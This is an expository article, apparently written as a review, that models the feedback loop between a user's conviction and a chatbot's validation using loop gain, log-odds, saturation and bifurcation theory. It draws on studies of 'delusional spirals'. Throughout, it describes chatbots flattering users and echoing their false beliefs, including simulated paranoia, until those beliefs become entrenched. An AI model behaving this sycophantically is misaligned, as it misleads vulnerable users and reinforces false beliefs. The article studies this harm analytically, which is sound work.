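# Loop gain, saturation and fixed points in models of user–chatbot belief feedback

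## The feedback loop between a user's conviction and a chatbot's agreement

A chatbot built on a large language model writes each reply by continuing the text of the conversation so far, including the user's messages. Its replies may in turn change the user's mind. Each side's output is therefore the other's input, which engineers call a feedback loop. Psychiatrists and computer scientists have recently used this idea to explain a kind of harm in which people come out of long conversations convinced of something false, such as that someone is watching them or that the chatbot is sentient. Journalists have called this "AI psychosis". A more exact name for the process is "delusional spiral", meaning a rise in confidence in a false belief over the course of a conversation.

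OpenAI has reported possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) calculate in *Characterizing the spiral* that this is about half a million people. The figure includes signs from any cause, so it doesn't measure how common spirals are.

Many feedback loops settle instead of growing without limit, and whether this one settles depends on a few quantities. Their names come from dynamical systems, the mathematics of rules that turn a system's state at one moment into its state at the next.

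### Once round the loop

In a hypothetical case, a retired bookkeeper spends an evening with old lottery results and thinks there is an even chance that they follow a pattern. He tells a chatbot what he has noticed and asks whether there is anything in it. The chatbot replies that he has a sharp eye, that the spacing is striking, and that other years would be worth a look. He looks at other years and finds more of the same, as one usually can in random numbers. He then writes that he has found a cycle and asks for help describing it, no longer asking whether it is real. The chatbot replies more warmly than before, partly because his message expresses less doubt and partly because its own earlier praise is now a premise of the conversation. By the fifth exchange he is asking for a name for the cycle and the chatbot offers six, although nobody has tested the cycle against a new draw.

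The two changing quantities in this story are the user's conviction, x (how strongly he holds the belief), and the chatbot's validation, y (how strongly its replies endorse it). Conviction affects validation with strength c, as when the bolder message drew the warmer reply, and validation affects conviction with strength b. Each quantity also depends on its own previous value. A share a of the bookkeeper's conviction survives to the next turn, and the rest, 1 − a, fades with his excitement. Validation persists with strength d, since earlier replies stay in the conversation and later ones tend to match them. Input from outside the conversation, u, such as Saturday's draw or a daughter who knows some statistics, can push conviction either way.

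### Log-odds

The models measure conviction in log-odds because percentages are awkward, since they stop at 100. The log-odds x of a probability p is the natural logarithm of the odds, p / (1 − p). Even odds are 1 to 1 and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so x = 0 means 50 percent, where the bookkeeper began. At x = 1.2 the odds are about 3.3 to 1, or 77 percent, and at x = 4.6 they are about 99 to 1, or 99 percent. Negative values represent disbelief, so x = −1.2 is about 23 percent.

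On the log-odds scale, independent pieces of evidence add. A reply that adds 1.2 moves a user from 50 percent to 77 percent, or from 99 percent to about 99.7 percent. The two steps are equal in log-odds, although the second looks negligible in percentages. Certainty corresponds to infinite log-odds, so a conviction can keep growing without ever reaching it.

This makes runaway growth hard to detect with a questionnaire. One user's x may have settled at 5 while another's climbs from 5 to 10 to 20. On a scale from 0 to 100, the first user will answer 99 and the second 99 or 100. Steady answers on a percentage scale are therefore weak evidence that x has settled.

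### Gain, saturation and fixed points

An everyday example of such a loop is a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker. The microphone picks up a cough, the amplifier makes it louder, and some of the sound from the loudspeaker returns to the microphone. The loop gain is the factor by which a small sound changes in one trip around the loop. If the gain is 0.8, the cough returns at 0.8 of its original size, then 0.64, then 0.51. After ten rounds about a tenth of it is left, so the room rings a little and falls quiet. If the gain is 1.2, the cough grows to about six times its original size after ten rounds, and the audience hears it as a howl.

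The howl eventually stops growing because an amplifier has a maximum output. Near that maximum, more sound at the microphone brings hardly any more from the loudspeaker. This flattening of a response as its input grows is called saturation. As the howl gets louder, saturation lowers the gain until each trip around the loop leaves the sound as loud as before.

A state that reproduces itself in this way is a fixed point. Silence is also a fixed point, since no sound in means no sound out, but with the gain at 1.2 it is unstable, because even the faintest cough moves the system away from it. The howl is stable because it returns to its previous level after a brief dip.

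Conversations differ from sound systems in a way that changes the arithmetic. A cough passes, whereas conviction and validation linger, and what lingers goes on having effects. If half of a nudge survives each turn, a nudge of 1 leaves a half behind it, then a quarter, and so on, and the whole series adds up to 2. In general the sum is 1/(1 − a) for the user and 1/(1 − d) for the chatbot. With persistence counted, the loop gain is therefore

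L = bc / ((1 − a)(1 − d)).

Greater persistence alone can make a disturbance grow instead of dying out. In two invented settings, b and c are both 0.4. If a and d are 0.5, L is 0.16/0.25, or 0.64, and a disturbance dies out. If a and d are 0.8, L is 0.16/0.04, or 4, and it grows. In the second setting, the user is no more impressionable from one turn to the next and the chatbot is no more compliant, but their earlier positions fade more slowly.

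A plot with present conviction on the horizontal axis and conviction one turn later on the vertical axis shows where a loop will end up. A single curve gives the next value for each present value if validation depends only on the message that has just arrived; otherwise y needs its own axis. Every point where the curve crosses the 45-degree line is a fixed point, because the next value there equals the present one. Tracing a conversation starts at some conviction on the horizontal axis. A vertical move to the curve gives the next value, and a horizontal move to the 45-degree line makes that value the new present one. Repeating these moves produces a staircase that climbs wherever the curve lies above the line and descends wherever it lies below.

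Stability depends on how steep the curve is at the crossing. *One-Dimensional Nonlinear Models* (2011), a textbook chapter on social-science applications, explains that small disturbances shrink if the slope there is smaller than 1 in absolute value and grow if it is larger than 1. The chapter's example is a population that increases by about a quarter per period while it is small and stops increasing at a ceiling of 10. From a start of 1 it goes to 1.225, then 1.49, then 1.81, and eventually approaches 10; from a start of 15 it falls toward 10. The curve crosses the line at zero and at 10. At zero the slope is 1.25, so a few animals arriving in an empty habitat will multiply. At 10 the slope is 0.75, so the population returns there after a small shock. In the sound system, silence corresponds to the unstable crossing at zero and the howl to the stable one at 10.

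When d is zero and both responses are straight lines, the slope is a + bc. This is below 1 exactly when the loop gain L is below 1, so either can be used to test for stability. A straight line that starts on the diagonal and rises more steeply never meets it again, and conviction then climbs without limit. A curve that starts out steep and flattens later does meet the diagonal again, and conviction settles at the crossing. Stability doesn't depend on whether the belief is true, so a false belief held at 99 percent can be as stable as a correct one.

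### The theory behind the models

These models formalise a verbal theory. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) call it bidirectional belief amplification. *Nature Mental Health* published the paper in March 2026; Dohnány and eight co-authors had posted the preprint in July 2025. The title borrows the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and strengthen in each other. The paper's central claim is that the danger arises in the interaction, so examining only the chatbot or only the user would miss it.

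The chatbot contributes to the loop mainly through sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users' views and validate them. Dohnány and colleagues trace this to training, in which developers have people score sample replies and then adjust the model towards replies that score well. People enjoy agreement and score it highly, so training makes the model more agreeable. The chatbot also contributes through role-play, the capacity of a language model to adapt its manner and apparent opinions to the conversation so far. For example, suspicious messages make suspicious replies more likely. In the notation above, both tendencies raise c. Role-play should also raise d, because the history to which the model adapts includes its own replies. Some products store information about the user between conversations, and in those products starting a new conversation may not reset the loop.

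Several tendencies in users raise b. Confirmation bias makes them give extra weight to whatever fits an existing belief, and motivated reasoning leads them towards the comfortable conclusion. They also carry over habits from talking to other people. A friend's confidence is usually informative, so it is sensible to take it into account, but a chatbot's text often sounds sure whether or not it is accurate. Users also tend to underestimate how sycophantic the chatbot is.

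According to the paper, the effect is likely to be stronger in some people than in others. People with psychosis are prone to forming confident beliefs on little evidence, which may mean that they give too much weight to new information relative to their existing beliefs. In the loop, this corresponds to a large b and a small a. On its own, that combination would make convictions form quickly but also fade quickly. A conviction would last only with continued validation, which a chatbot is always available to provide.

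In the theory, the beliefs that a chatbot can reinforce include beliefs about the chatbot itself, for example that it understands the user or is a friend. As these grow stronger, the chatbot's next reply has more influence, so b rises during the conversation. The user may also withdraw from other people, which lowers u. A model that holds b and u constant omits both changes, so a slow start could easily look harmless. It is uncertain, however, how much the attachment matters. Dohnány and colleagues concede that direct evidence for it is limited, and they cite a study in which seeing a chatbot as intelligent predicted shifts in belief better than seeing it as conscious did.

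In this loop, a chatbot's "belief" means what its text endorses. Dohnány and colleagues use the word as shorthand for the capacity to play the part of someone who holds beliefs, without making a strong claim about sentience. Augustin and colleagues go further and accept *folie à deux* only as a metaphor, since a chatbot has no beliefs to share and no dominant partner passes on a pre-existing delusion. They are right about the metaphor, but the loop doesn't require the chatbot to hold beliefs, because the user responds to its text and y measures that text.

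In June 2026, Augustin and colleagues proposed the "amplification spiral", a hypothesis that combines sycophancy with chatbots' tendencies to mirror a user's wording and to produce material tailored to that user's ideas and history. They regard it as compatible with bidirectional belief amplification, but it exposes a weakness in any model with a single y. A reply that says "you are right" and one that adds three paragraphs of invented support may endorse a belief equally strongly, yet give the user very different material to build on.

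Neither group presents its account as established. Dohnány and colleagues call many aspects of theirs speculative and do not know how common the dynamic is. Their supporting evidence is simulated conversations between two copies of a language model, and similar dynamics that two of them have seen in patients at UK clinics. Augustin and colleagues say that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion, and that their spiral does not by itself explain why only a minority of users are affected. A model of the loop could explain this, though the explanation is untested. People differ in a, b and u, and a small difference has a large effect if it raises L above one.

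### What the evidence has to settle

A transcript in which conviction and validation rise together is not enough to establish whether the gain is above one, or for whom and at what level of conviction. Suppose the bookkeeper would have talked himself into his cycle anyway and the chatbot only echoed him. Then c is large but b is zero, so L is zero and there is no loop, even though the conversation reads like a spiral.

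When the gain exceeds one, the user's conviction grows until something stops it. The chatbot may have no stronger way to agree, a friend or the result of Saturday's draw may interrupt the loop, or the user may close the window. The cause matters in practice because a belief that has settled at a stable fixed point will return after a brief interruption, while one that depends on constant validation will fade.

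Answering both questions depends on whether researchers can measure the quantities involved. An experimenter can hold one side of the loop fixed and observe the other, but doing so breaks the loop. Conversation logs donated by users keep the loop intact, but they record only what people typed and don't directly measure how sure they were.

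## Linear models: when mutual reinforcement grows and when it settles

In the simplest model of the loop, every influence is proportional to its cause. A message with twice the conviction draws twice the validation, and twice the validation moves the user twice as far. Two lines then describe each turn:

next x = ax + by + u

next y = cx + dy

As before, a and d stand for persistence, b and c for the two influences, and u for the outside input. The four coefficients are positive or zero and don't change during the conversation.

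Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, distinguish the same four influences between messages, which they call belief entrenchment (a), belief reinforcement (b), belief mirroring (c) and self-consistency maintenance (d). They expect the system to damp itself if the influence of a delusional message decays faster than new delusional messages appear. The linear model makes this condition exact.

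### The condition for stability

At a fixed point, the next values equal the present ones. The second line then gives y = cx/(1 − d), and substituting this into the first gives

x = Lx + u/(1 − a), where L = bc/((1 − a)(1 − d)).

The fixed point is therefore

x* = [u/(1 − a)] / (1 − L).

The term u/(1 − a) is where conviction would settle without a chatbot, and the loop multiplies it by 1/(1 − L).

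Whether a conversation approaches this point depends on what happens to a deviation from it. Deviations follow the same two lines without u. After a few turns they usually keep the same proportions and change by a constant factor r per turn, so that rx = ax + by and ry = cx + dy. Rearranging gives (r − a)x = by and (r − d)y = cx, and multiplying these two equations and cancelling xy leaves

(r − a)(r − d) = bc.

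The larger solution determines the model's long-run behavior. Once r exceeds both a and d, the left side, (r − a)(r − d), rises with r. The larger solution is therefore below 1 exactly when a and d are below 1 and bc is below (1 − a)(1 − d). This last condition is the same as L < 1.

Mathematicians call this larger solution the spectral radius of the system. When a and d are below 1, L and r are always on the same side of 1, but L adds up all the delayed effects of a nudge on one trip round the loop, whereas r is the growth per turn. The spectral radius is a more convenient test for larger groups because it is defined for a system of any size. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), for example, applies it to language models that pass false claims to one another.

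### One loop at three strengths

Suppose half of each state carries over to the next turn (a = d = 0.5) and a steady outside input of 0.3 favours the belief. The input could be a magazine about lottery systems that the bookkeeper reads regularly. Without the chatbot, his conviction would settle at 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, or 65 percent. In the table, he starts at even odds, the chatbot starts neutral, and only b and c vary. All the settings are invented.

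| b and c | L | r | x after 10 turns | x after 20 turns | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.9 | 1.14 (76%) | 1.48 (82%) | settles at 1.67 (84%) |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.65 (84%) | 3.15 (96%) | rises by 0.15 a turn |
| 0.6 | 1.44 | 1.1 | 2.53 (93%) | 8.73 (99.98%) | deviations grow 10% a turn |

A loop gain L below 1 prevents unlimited growth, but the loop still amplifies and can bring a belief close to certainty. The magazine alone adds 0.6 to the bookkeeper's log-odds, which would leave him at 65 percent. With L at 0.64, the first trip round the loop returns 0.64 of that, or 0.38, the next returns 0.25, and the whole series adds up to 1.67, so he ends at 84 percent. If L were 0.9, the same magazine would take him to 6, or 99.8 percent, and he would stay there.

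Economists use the same arithmetic for public spending, where each round of spending becomes someone's income and prompts a smaller round. In *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, Bos and Bosi (2026) draw the comparison with Keynesian models for a similar term in their theory.

When L is 1, each trip around the loop returns as much as went in, so a steady input accumulates at a constant rate. When L is 1.44, the formula for x* still gives a fixed point, −1.36 or 20 percent, but it is unstable. The distance from it grows by 10 percent a turn and doubles in about seven turns. The linear loop amplifies doubt as readily as belief, so a conversation that starts with x and y summing to less than −3 moves towards certain disbelief, despite the magazine.

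A short conversation is poor evidence of whether the loop gain L is above or below 1. With the same a, d and u, and b equal to c, conviction after ten turns is 82 percent if L is 0.9 and 86 percent if L is 1.1.

### Averaging and adding

Whether L can exceed 1 depends partly on how a user treats a reply. Suppose the user and the chatbot both assign a claim a probability of 70 percent. If the user averages the chatbot's opinion with his own, he stays at 70 percent, but if he treats it as independent evidence, he adds the two log-odds of 0.85 each and moves to 84 percent.

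*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models people who repeatedly average one another's beliefs with the output of an AI system, which retrains on the population's beliefs. Each person's weights add up to 1, and so do the system's, so in the two-variable model a + b = 1 and c + d = 1, which makes L exactly 1. Nothing accumulates, because no new information arrives after the start, and beliefs always converge to a consensus within the range of the initial ones. The consensus can still be wrong, since feedback changes how much each person's initial information counts. If the system retrains too quickly, no range of training weights reliably makes the consensus more accurate than it would be without AI.

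Bos and Bosi drop the requirement that the weights add up to 1. Their two variables are the average distortion in a society's beliefs and the distortion in an AI system's output. At each retraining, the system's new distortion is γ times its old distortion plus 1 − γ times society's, so c = 1 − γ and d = γ. The γ terms cancel in the formula for L, leaving b/(1 − a). This agrees with their stability boundary, which is b = 1 − a in the present notation. The speed of retraining therefore affects how fast distortions grow or fade, but not whether they grow or fade.

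In this model, a includes a factor for how much the social network amplifies content, for example through resharing or ranking algorithms. If that factor is 1 or less and people verify or forget even a little of what they hear, a + b is always below 1. The model can therefore be unstable only if the network itself amplifies distortions.

### The lock-in theorem

People who add up evidence are at greater risk of failing to learn the truth than people who average it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about when this failure happens to people who add up evidence. A group of N agents tries to estimate an unknown number μ. In each round, every agent takes a measurement with random error, and the average of its own measurements is its private estimate. The precision of an estimate is the reciprocal of its variance, and the private precision p grows in proportion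 to the number of rounds.

Each agent also has an aggregate belief, with precision q, that combines its private estimate with other agents' reports. Agents report only their aggregate beliefs, so the recipient can't tell how much of a report is based on new measurements and how much on the recipient's own earlier reports.

A trust matrix W contains the weight that each agent gives to each of the others. With a weight of 0, an agent ignores the other's report. With a weight of 0.9 it discounts the report's stated precision by a tenth, and with a weight of 1 it accepts that precision in full. Weights above 1 mean that it trusts the other's belief more than its own. Precision then follows the rule

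q(t+1) = p(t+1) + Wq(t).

The new aggregate estimate is an average of the private estimate and the reported ones, weighted by these precisions.

In the theorem, convergence to the truth depends on the spectral radius of W. If it is below 1, every agent's estimate converges to the truth with probability 1. If it is above 1, at least one agent's estimate has zero probability of converging to the truth, and if W is also invertible, this is true of every agent's estimate.

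The theorem as printed refers to the private estimate. This must be a slip, because the average of an agent's own independent measurements converges to the truth whatever the other agents report. The proof in the appendix defines the error using the aggregate estimate, and the theorem makes sense with that definition.

To apply the result to chatbots, Qiu and colleagues consider one AI system and N − 1 users who don't talk to one another. The system trusts each user to degree λ1, and each user trusts the system to degree λ2. The spectral radius is then the square root of (N − 1)λ1λ2, which puts the threshold at

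(N − 1)λ1λ2 = 1.

Everyone learns the truth at or below this value, and nobody does above it. The product is the group's loop gain. In the two-variable notation, b is λ2 and c is the sum of λ1 over all users. Both a and d are zero because agents rebuild their aggregate beliefs in every round from private data and reports.

Qiu and colleagues ran 15 simulations at each of three values of the product. At 0.9, the collective belief converged to the true value. At 1.0, it still tended towards the truth, but with too much confidence. At 1.1, it converged to a false value in every run.

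### Why early errors win

New measurements add to private precision at a steady rate, and their echoes contribute a further part, Wq. Below the threshold, the echoes of each measurement fade and total precision grows linearly. Above it, the echoes grow exponentially and soon far exceed what new measurements can add. The belief then stays close to where it was when the echoes began to dominate, which reflects chance errors in the early measurements.

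Suppose that one user and one AI system take equally good measurements and trust each other equally. The following figures are not in the paper but follow from its rule for precision. With trust of 0.9 in each direction (a product of 0.81), stated precision tends towards 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or ten times private precision. It is already four times as high after ten rounds. Their belief converges to the truth almost as accurately as if they had pooled their measurements. But together they have only twice the data of a single agent, so they claim five times the precision that the data support, because they count echoed reports as new evidence.

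With trust of 1.1 in each direction, the measurements from the first ten rounds keep about 61 percent of the total weight, however long the exchange continues. Even after thousands of rounds, the belief is only about as accurate as an ordinary average over 21 rounds, but its stated precision still grows by about 10 percent a round.

When trust is exactly 1, stated precision grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds. Early measurements count for more than late ones, but the share of the weight held by any fixed set of measurements shrinks toward zero as the rounds continue. This explains why the simulations with trust of 1.0 were overconfident but still moved toward the truth.

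The appendix proof contains a second mistake. Its weights on early errors shrink faster than its error equation implies. The conclusion still holds, because either set of weights leaves a random error that never averages out.

Rahimian and Jadbabaie (2016), in *Bayesian Learning without Recall*, had already proved a similar result for beliefs in log-odds. Their agents combine new private signals with their neighbours' beliefs, but don't consider how those beliefs arose. In a connected network with a spectral radius above 1, no agent learns the truth, and the weight on each signal grows geometrically with its age. Rahimian and Jadbabaie attribute this to the agents' failure to correct for repetition. In this model, a network of two agents who listen only to each other has a spectral radius of exactly 1, and both can learn the truth.

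### Constant trust and unlimited validation

Under lock-in, each of Qiu and colleagues' agents has a private estimate that converges to the truth and an aggregate belief that doesn't. Eventually the two are much further apart than the stated precision allows. The agent never takes this as a sign that something is wrong with the reports, though a person might.

A model with constant trust cannot represent any such discovery. Qiu and colleagues extend the theorem to trust that changes slowly, but only if the loop gain always stays above some fixed value greater than 1, so the extension does not cover a collapse of trust. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who suspects sycophancy and estimates its degree from the replies. If the chatbot is too sycophantic, she notices quickly and becomes sceptical,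 which in the linear model would be a fall in b. In the simulations, however, an informed user can still spiral.

The chatbot's responsiveness, c, can also rise or fall during the exchange. *Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) describes a model by Gallacher in which the degree of sycophancy responds to the user's satisfaction, and this speeds up the spiral.

The linear model also sets no upper limit on conviction or validation. With L at 1.44 in the earlier example, conviction reaches 24.8 on the thirtieth turn, or odds of about 60 billion to 1. Validation would have to grow to match, but no chatbot can give a reply that emphatic. Bos and Bosi present their linear equation as an approximation that holds near the truth, so unlimited growth in it means only that distortions leave the region where the equation applies.

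L therefore predicts whether a small conviction will start to grow more reliably than it predicts where that conviction will end up. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) finds a comparable threshold in a nonlinear model in log-odds. In the symmetrical version of the model, an undecided user moves towards one extreme or the other once the strength of the chatbot's echoing, multiplied by the user's love of flattery, exceeds the rate at which opinions drift back to neutral. Close to neutral, this condition is the same comparison of gain with leak as in the linear model.

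### What it means for an AI system to trust its users

In the lock-in theorem, λ1 represents the strength of preference learning, the training that adjusts a language model to what people like. A model trained this way doesn't store a precision for each user and add them up, so it is unclear how to measure λ1. Preference learning also happens between versions of a model, while a delusional spiral can develop within one conversation.

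Such a spiral does not require further training. Across 300 simulations by Dohnány and colleagues, paranoia in the simulated user drove paranoia in the chatbot and vice versa. The chatbot, GPT-4o-mini, responded to the text of the conversation without learning anything permanent from it. Within a conversation, c therefore measures responsiveness to context.

Qiu and colleagues also tested their hypothesis with agents that exchange opinions in words. GPT-4.1-Nano played both 100 people with views on four topics from a Reddit debating forum and an "authority" that they repeatedly consulted, which drew its own views from the group. Diversity fell on all four topics, and opinions gathered near one end of the scale or the other.

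This version gives the authority a concrete way to learn from its users, but the prompts make the result less convincing. They described the authority as having expertise and required the agents to take an unambiguous stance, which may account for some of the agreement and extremity. They also described trust in words, such as "high trust", so the runs provide no number to compare with the threshold of 1.

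### One user or many

Because of the factor N − 1, lock-in requires less trust when there are more users. Trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough with 100 users, but with a single user λ1λ2 must exceed 1, so at least one side must trust the other's belief more than its own.

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust tends to shrink as groups grow. They suggest that a poll of 5 million people may influence a reader less than a private discussion with five friends. If the AI system averages its users' beliefs instead of adding them up, λ1 falls in proportion to the number of users, and the threshold no longer depends on that number. The AI systems in the models of Acemoglu and colleagues and of Bos and Bosi take averages.

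A shared system also amplifies only what its users have in common. It blends all their reports and sends everyone the same answer, so in the trust matrix the growth factor for differences between users is zero. The loop can strengthen a misconception that ten thousand people share, but the bookkeeper's lottery cycle, which nobody else believes in, would disappear when the reports are blended.

The user's loop runs through the text of his own conversation, which has no other users, but persistence can take their place. With a and d at 0.5, the loop gain exceeds 1 once b and c both exceed 0.5, and neither side has to trust the other more than itself.

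## Saturation: how bounded responses create stable false beliefs

Runaway growth in the linear model depends on the chatbot's replies becoming more and more emphatic. Once the chatbot has told the bookkeeper that his cycle is a remarkable and undeniable discovery, a more confident message from him can't make its reply much more emphatic.

### A bounded reply

The simplest way to represent this limit is to replace the term cx with c·tanh(x). The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that nearly equals x when x is small and levels off at 1 and −1. A hesitant user with x = 0.1 gets almost the same validation as before, since tanh(0.1) is 0.0997. But tanh(3) is already 0.995, so a user who goes from 3 to 6 gains half a percent more validation for twice the conviction. The two lines become

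next x = ax + by + u

next y = c·tanh(x) + dy

At a fixed point, y = c·tanh(x)/(1 − d), and substituting this into the first line gives

x = L·tanh(x) + u/(1 − a).

L is defined as before, but it now equals the loop gain only near x = 0. Elsewhere the local gain is L times the slope of tanh, or L(1 − tanh²(x)), which shrinks as conviction grows in either direction.

With L = 1.44 and no outside input, there are three fixed points. The one at zero is unstable because the local gain there is 1.44. The second is at x = 1.2, where tanh(x) is 0.834 and 1.44 times 0.834 is 1.2, and the third is at x = −1.2. These two correspond to beliefs of 77 percent and 23 percent, and both are stable because the local gain at each is about 0.44. With a and d at 0.5 and b and c at 0.6, as in the linear example, a small deviation from the 77 percent state shrinks by about 17 percent a turn.

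A gain above one therefore keeps the user from staying undecided, but it doesn't necessarily make him certain. Since tanh never exceeds 1, his conviction stays below L without outside input, so he can reach 99 percent confidence only if L is above about 4.6.

Loops with bounded and unbounded replies are hard to tell apart early in a conversation. If conviction and validation both start at 0.1 in this setting, the user reaches 64 percent after twenty turns with bounded replies and 66 percent with unbounded ones.

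Models of this kind are older than chatbots. In *Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics with Tunable Sensitivity*, Bizyaeva, Franci and Leonard (2020) applied a saturating function to the opinions people exchange, reasoning that nearly every natural or artificial signalling network has limits on what it can sense and do. They also wanted to avoid an oddity of linear averaging, in which two people attract each other more strongly the further apart their opinions are. Xing, Bizyaeva and Johansson (2026) extend a recent version of the model to very large groups in *Behavior of Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics over Large Networks*. In that version, the neutral state is stable as long as people's attention to one another, multiplied by the strength of their influence, is less than the rate at which opinions fade. Above that threshold, which is the condition L = 1 for a whole network, people take a side even when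 nothing favours either one.

The loop entrenches true beliefs as readily as false ones. If the bookkeeper had started slightly sceptical, the same chatbot would have settled him at 23 percent, and he would have been right. Entrenching a false belief can do more harm, though. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) considers a rational user whose chatbot supplies only examples that fit his hypothesis. This merely narrows a well-grounded view, but if the user is exploring a misconception, it can make him certain when he ought to have doubts.

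### Saturation without a leak

Bounded replies stop conviction from growing only if the user also forgets. The table below compares the four combinations, assuming b and c are positive and the chatbot's persistence d is below 1.

| | Conviction leaks (a < 1) | No leak (a = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Linear validation** | Settles if L is below 1; can grow exponentially if L is above 1 | Can grow exponentially however small b and c are |
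| **Saturating validation** | Stays finite, whatever the value of L | Rises by a constant amount each turn |

In the bottom right cell, validation levels off at c/(1 − d), and each turn then adds b times that amount to conviction. With b and c at 0.6 and d at 0.5, conviction rises by 0.72 per turn, which roughly doubles the odds. Conviction keeps growing because none of it fades between turns. Ten turns after the user reaches 99 percent, his odds are about 130,000 to 1, although as a percentage his confidence has only risen to about 99.999.

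An ideal reasoner has no leak when a question's answer is fixed, because evidence about a fixed fact doesn't go stale, so there is no reason to discount it. The simulated user in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* therefore belongs in the right-hand column. A steady supply of one-sided replies, none stronger than the last, is enough to bring such a user arbitrarily close to certainty.

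### Where the ceiling sits

The ceiling discussed so far is in the chatbot's wording, and two experiments suggest that many chatbots have such a ceiling. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions and reworded each as statements of the same claim with different degrees of certainty. They gave all the versions to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and two language models graded the replies for sycophancy. On their statistical model's scale, replies scored −2.93 for questions, −0.14 for plain statements, 0.72 for claims beginning "I believe" or "the user believes", and 0.82 for claims of being convinced. Moving from plain statement to belief added 0.86, but moving from belief to conviction added only 0.10. The grading scale didn't cause this flattening, since it ran to 15 and no reply scored above 11.

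The ordering is open to doubt, however, because in ordinary English "al dente pasta is preferable" sounds surer than "I believe al dente pasta is preferable". The rise from statement to belief may reflect the mention of a person who holds the view rather than greater certainty. The comparison between believing and being convinced avoids this problem, and the difference there is small.

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, varied certainty more directly. They added a remark such as "I think maybe", "I think probably" or "I'm certain" to a prompt, once in favour of an answer and once against it, and compared how often the model gave that answer. When Mistral Large 3 judged personal conflicts posted on Reddit, it gave a verdict about 3.5 times as often after a "maybe" remark in favour of it as after one against it. The ratio was 4.8 for "probably" and 5.0 for "certain", so it levelled off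 roughly as tanh does.

The response had a different shape in other cases. Gemma 3's response to remarks ending in "isn't it?" peaked at the middle level of certainty. Llama 4 Scout's compliance was still rising steeply at the highest level when it was told to "consider" that one of two answers was better. On debate questions, firm insistence made Claude Haiku 4.5 less likely to agree. When a chatbot agrees less as the user becomes more certain, the local gain is negative, which limits conviction more tightly than tanh does. Bhalla and Gligorić's results rule out a strictly linear response for several models, but they don't support any single curve in its place. Both experiments used single messages, so they can't show whether a chatbot finds new ways to agree over a hundred turns.

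The ceiling can also be in the user's response to praise. People may discount the tenth compliment, or stop noticing the difference between warm and very warm. In the equations, b·tanh(y) then replaces b·y, and the chatbot's reply is linear again. Bizyaeva and colleagues note that saturating incoming or outgoing opinions makes no difference to the general behaviour of their model. But where saturation occurs greatly changes the effect of a more sycophantic chatbot. With a and d at 0.5 and b and c at 0.6, the user settles at 77 percent if the chatbot's wording saturates and at 73 percent if the user's response does. Doubling c raises the 77 percent to 95, but the 73 percent only to 77. When the user's response saturates, conviction can't exceed b/(1 − a), or 1.2 in this example, however strong the praise.

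The limits of the probability scale don't bound x when each side responds to log-odds, but they matter when one side responds to a percentage. If the chatbot's warmth is proportional to how far the user's stated probability is from 50 percent, then as a function of log-odds it is exactly c·tanh(x/2). This response saturates, because moving from 99 to 99.9 percent barely changes the distance from 50 percent.

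The user's sense of probability may have a limit too. *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty Underlies the Distortion* describes a "bounded log-odds" model, in which people represent probabilities as log-odds on an internal scale with upper and lower limits. If people represent convictions the same way, x can't exceed the upper limit, even without a leak. But the model was built to explain how people judge probabilities and relative frequencies, and a belief that one is being watched may not work like an estimate of how many dots are black.

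### A user who moves between two views

*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, June 2026) places the limit in the user's tendency to drift back from extreme views. Its model runs in continuous time, so it describes the rate at which conviction changes instead of its value on the next turn.

Ghosh and colleagues start with a user who can hold either of two interpretations, one delusional and one objective. The probabilities of the two are p and 1 − p. The user moves from the objective view to the delusional one at rate r₁ and back at rate r₂, so that

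dp/dt = r₁(1 − p) − r₂p.

Conviction is again x = ln(p/(1 − p)). A small change in p changes x by that amount divided by p(1 − p). Dividing the equation by p(1 − p) therefore gives

dx/dt = r₁/p − r₂/(1 − p) = r₁(1 + e⁻ˣ) − r₂(1 + eˣ).

This is the restoring term, which brings a user without a chatbot to x = ln(r₁/r₂), or 50 percent if the two rates are equal. With equal rates r, the term simplifies to −2r·sinh(x), where sinh(x) = (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/2 is close to x near zero and grows exponentially further out. The pull back towards neutral is 23 times as strong at 98 percent (x = 4) as at 73 percent (x = 1), whereas a constant leak rate would make it four times as strong.

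The chatbot then echoes the user's conviction with strength a_e, and the user responds to the echo with strength a_f, which Ghosh and colleagues describe as his love of flattery. The gain is the product of the two. They call it a, but since a already stands for persistence, it is g here. Adding it gives the full equation,

dx/dt = gx + r₁(1 + e⁻ˣ) − r₂(1 + eˣ).

Because g is a product, halving the chatbot's echo has the same effect as halving the user's taste for it. An ideal chatbot has no echo, and a fully informed user has almost no taste for flattery, so g is close to zero in either case. Informed users are therefore safe by definition in this model, but in Chandra and colleagues' simulations, a user who suspects sycophancy can still spiral.

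### The pitchfork

With equal rates, the equation is dx/dt = gx − 2r·sinh(x). Near zero, sinh(x) is almost x, so dx/dt is about (g − 2r)x. Any small leaning therefore fades if g is below 2r, but grows if g is above 2r, making the neutral state unstable. The ratio g/(2r) plays the same role as L in the turn-by-turn model.

Any other fixed point must satisfy sinh(x)/x = g/(2r). The left side is 1 at x = 0 and increases as x moves away from zero in either direction, so there are no solutions when g < 2r and exactly two, at ±x, when g > 2r. A plot of the fixed points against g shows a single line that splits into three at g = 2r. This split is a pitchfork bifurcation, and its middle branch is the unstable neutral state.

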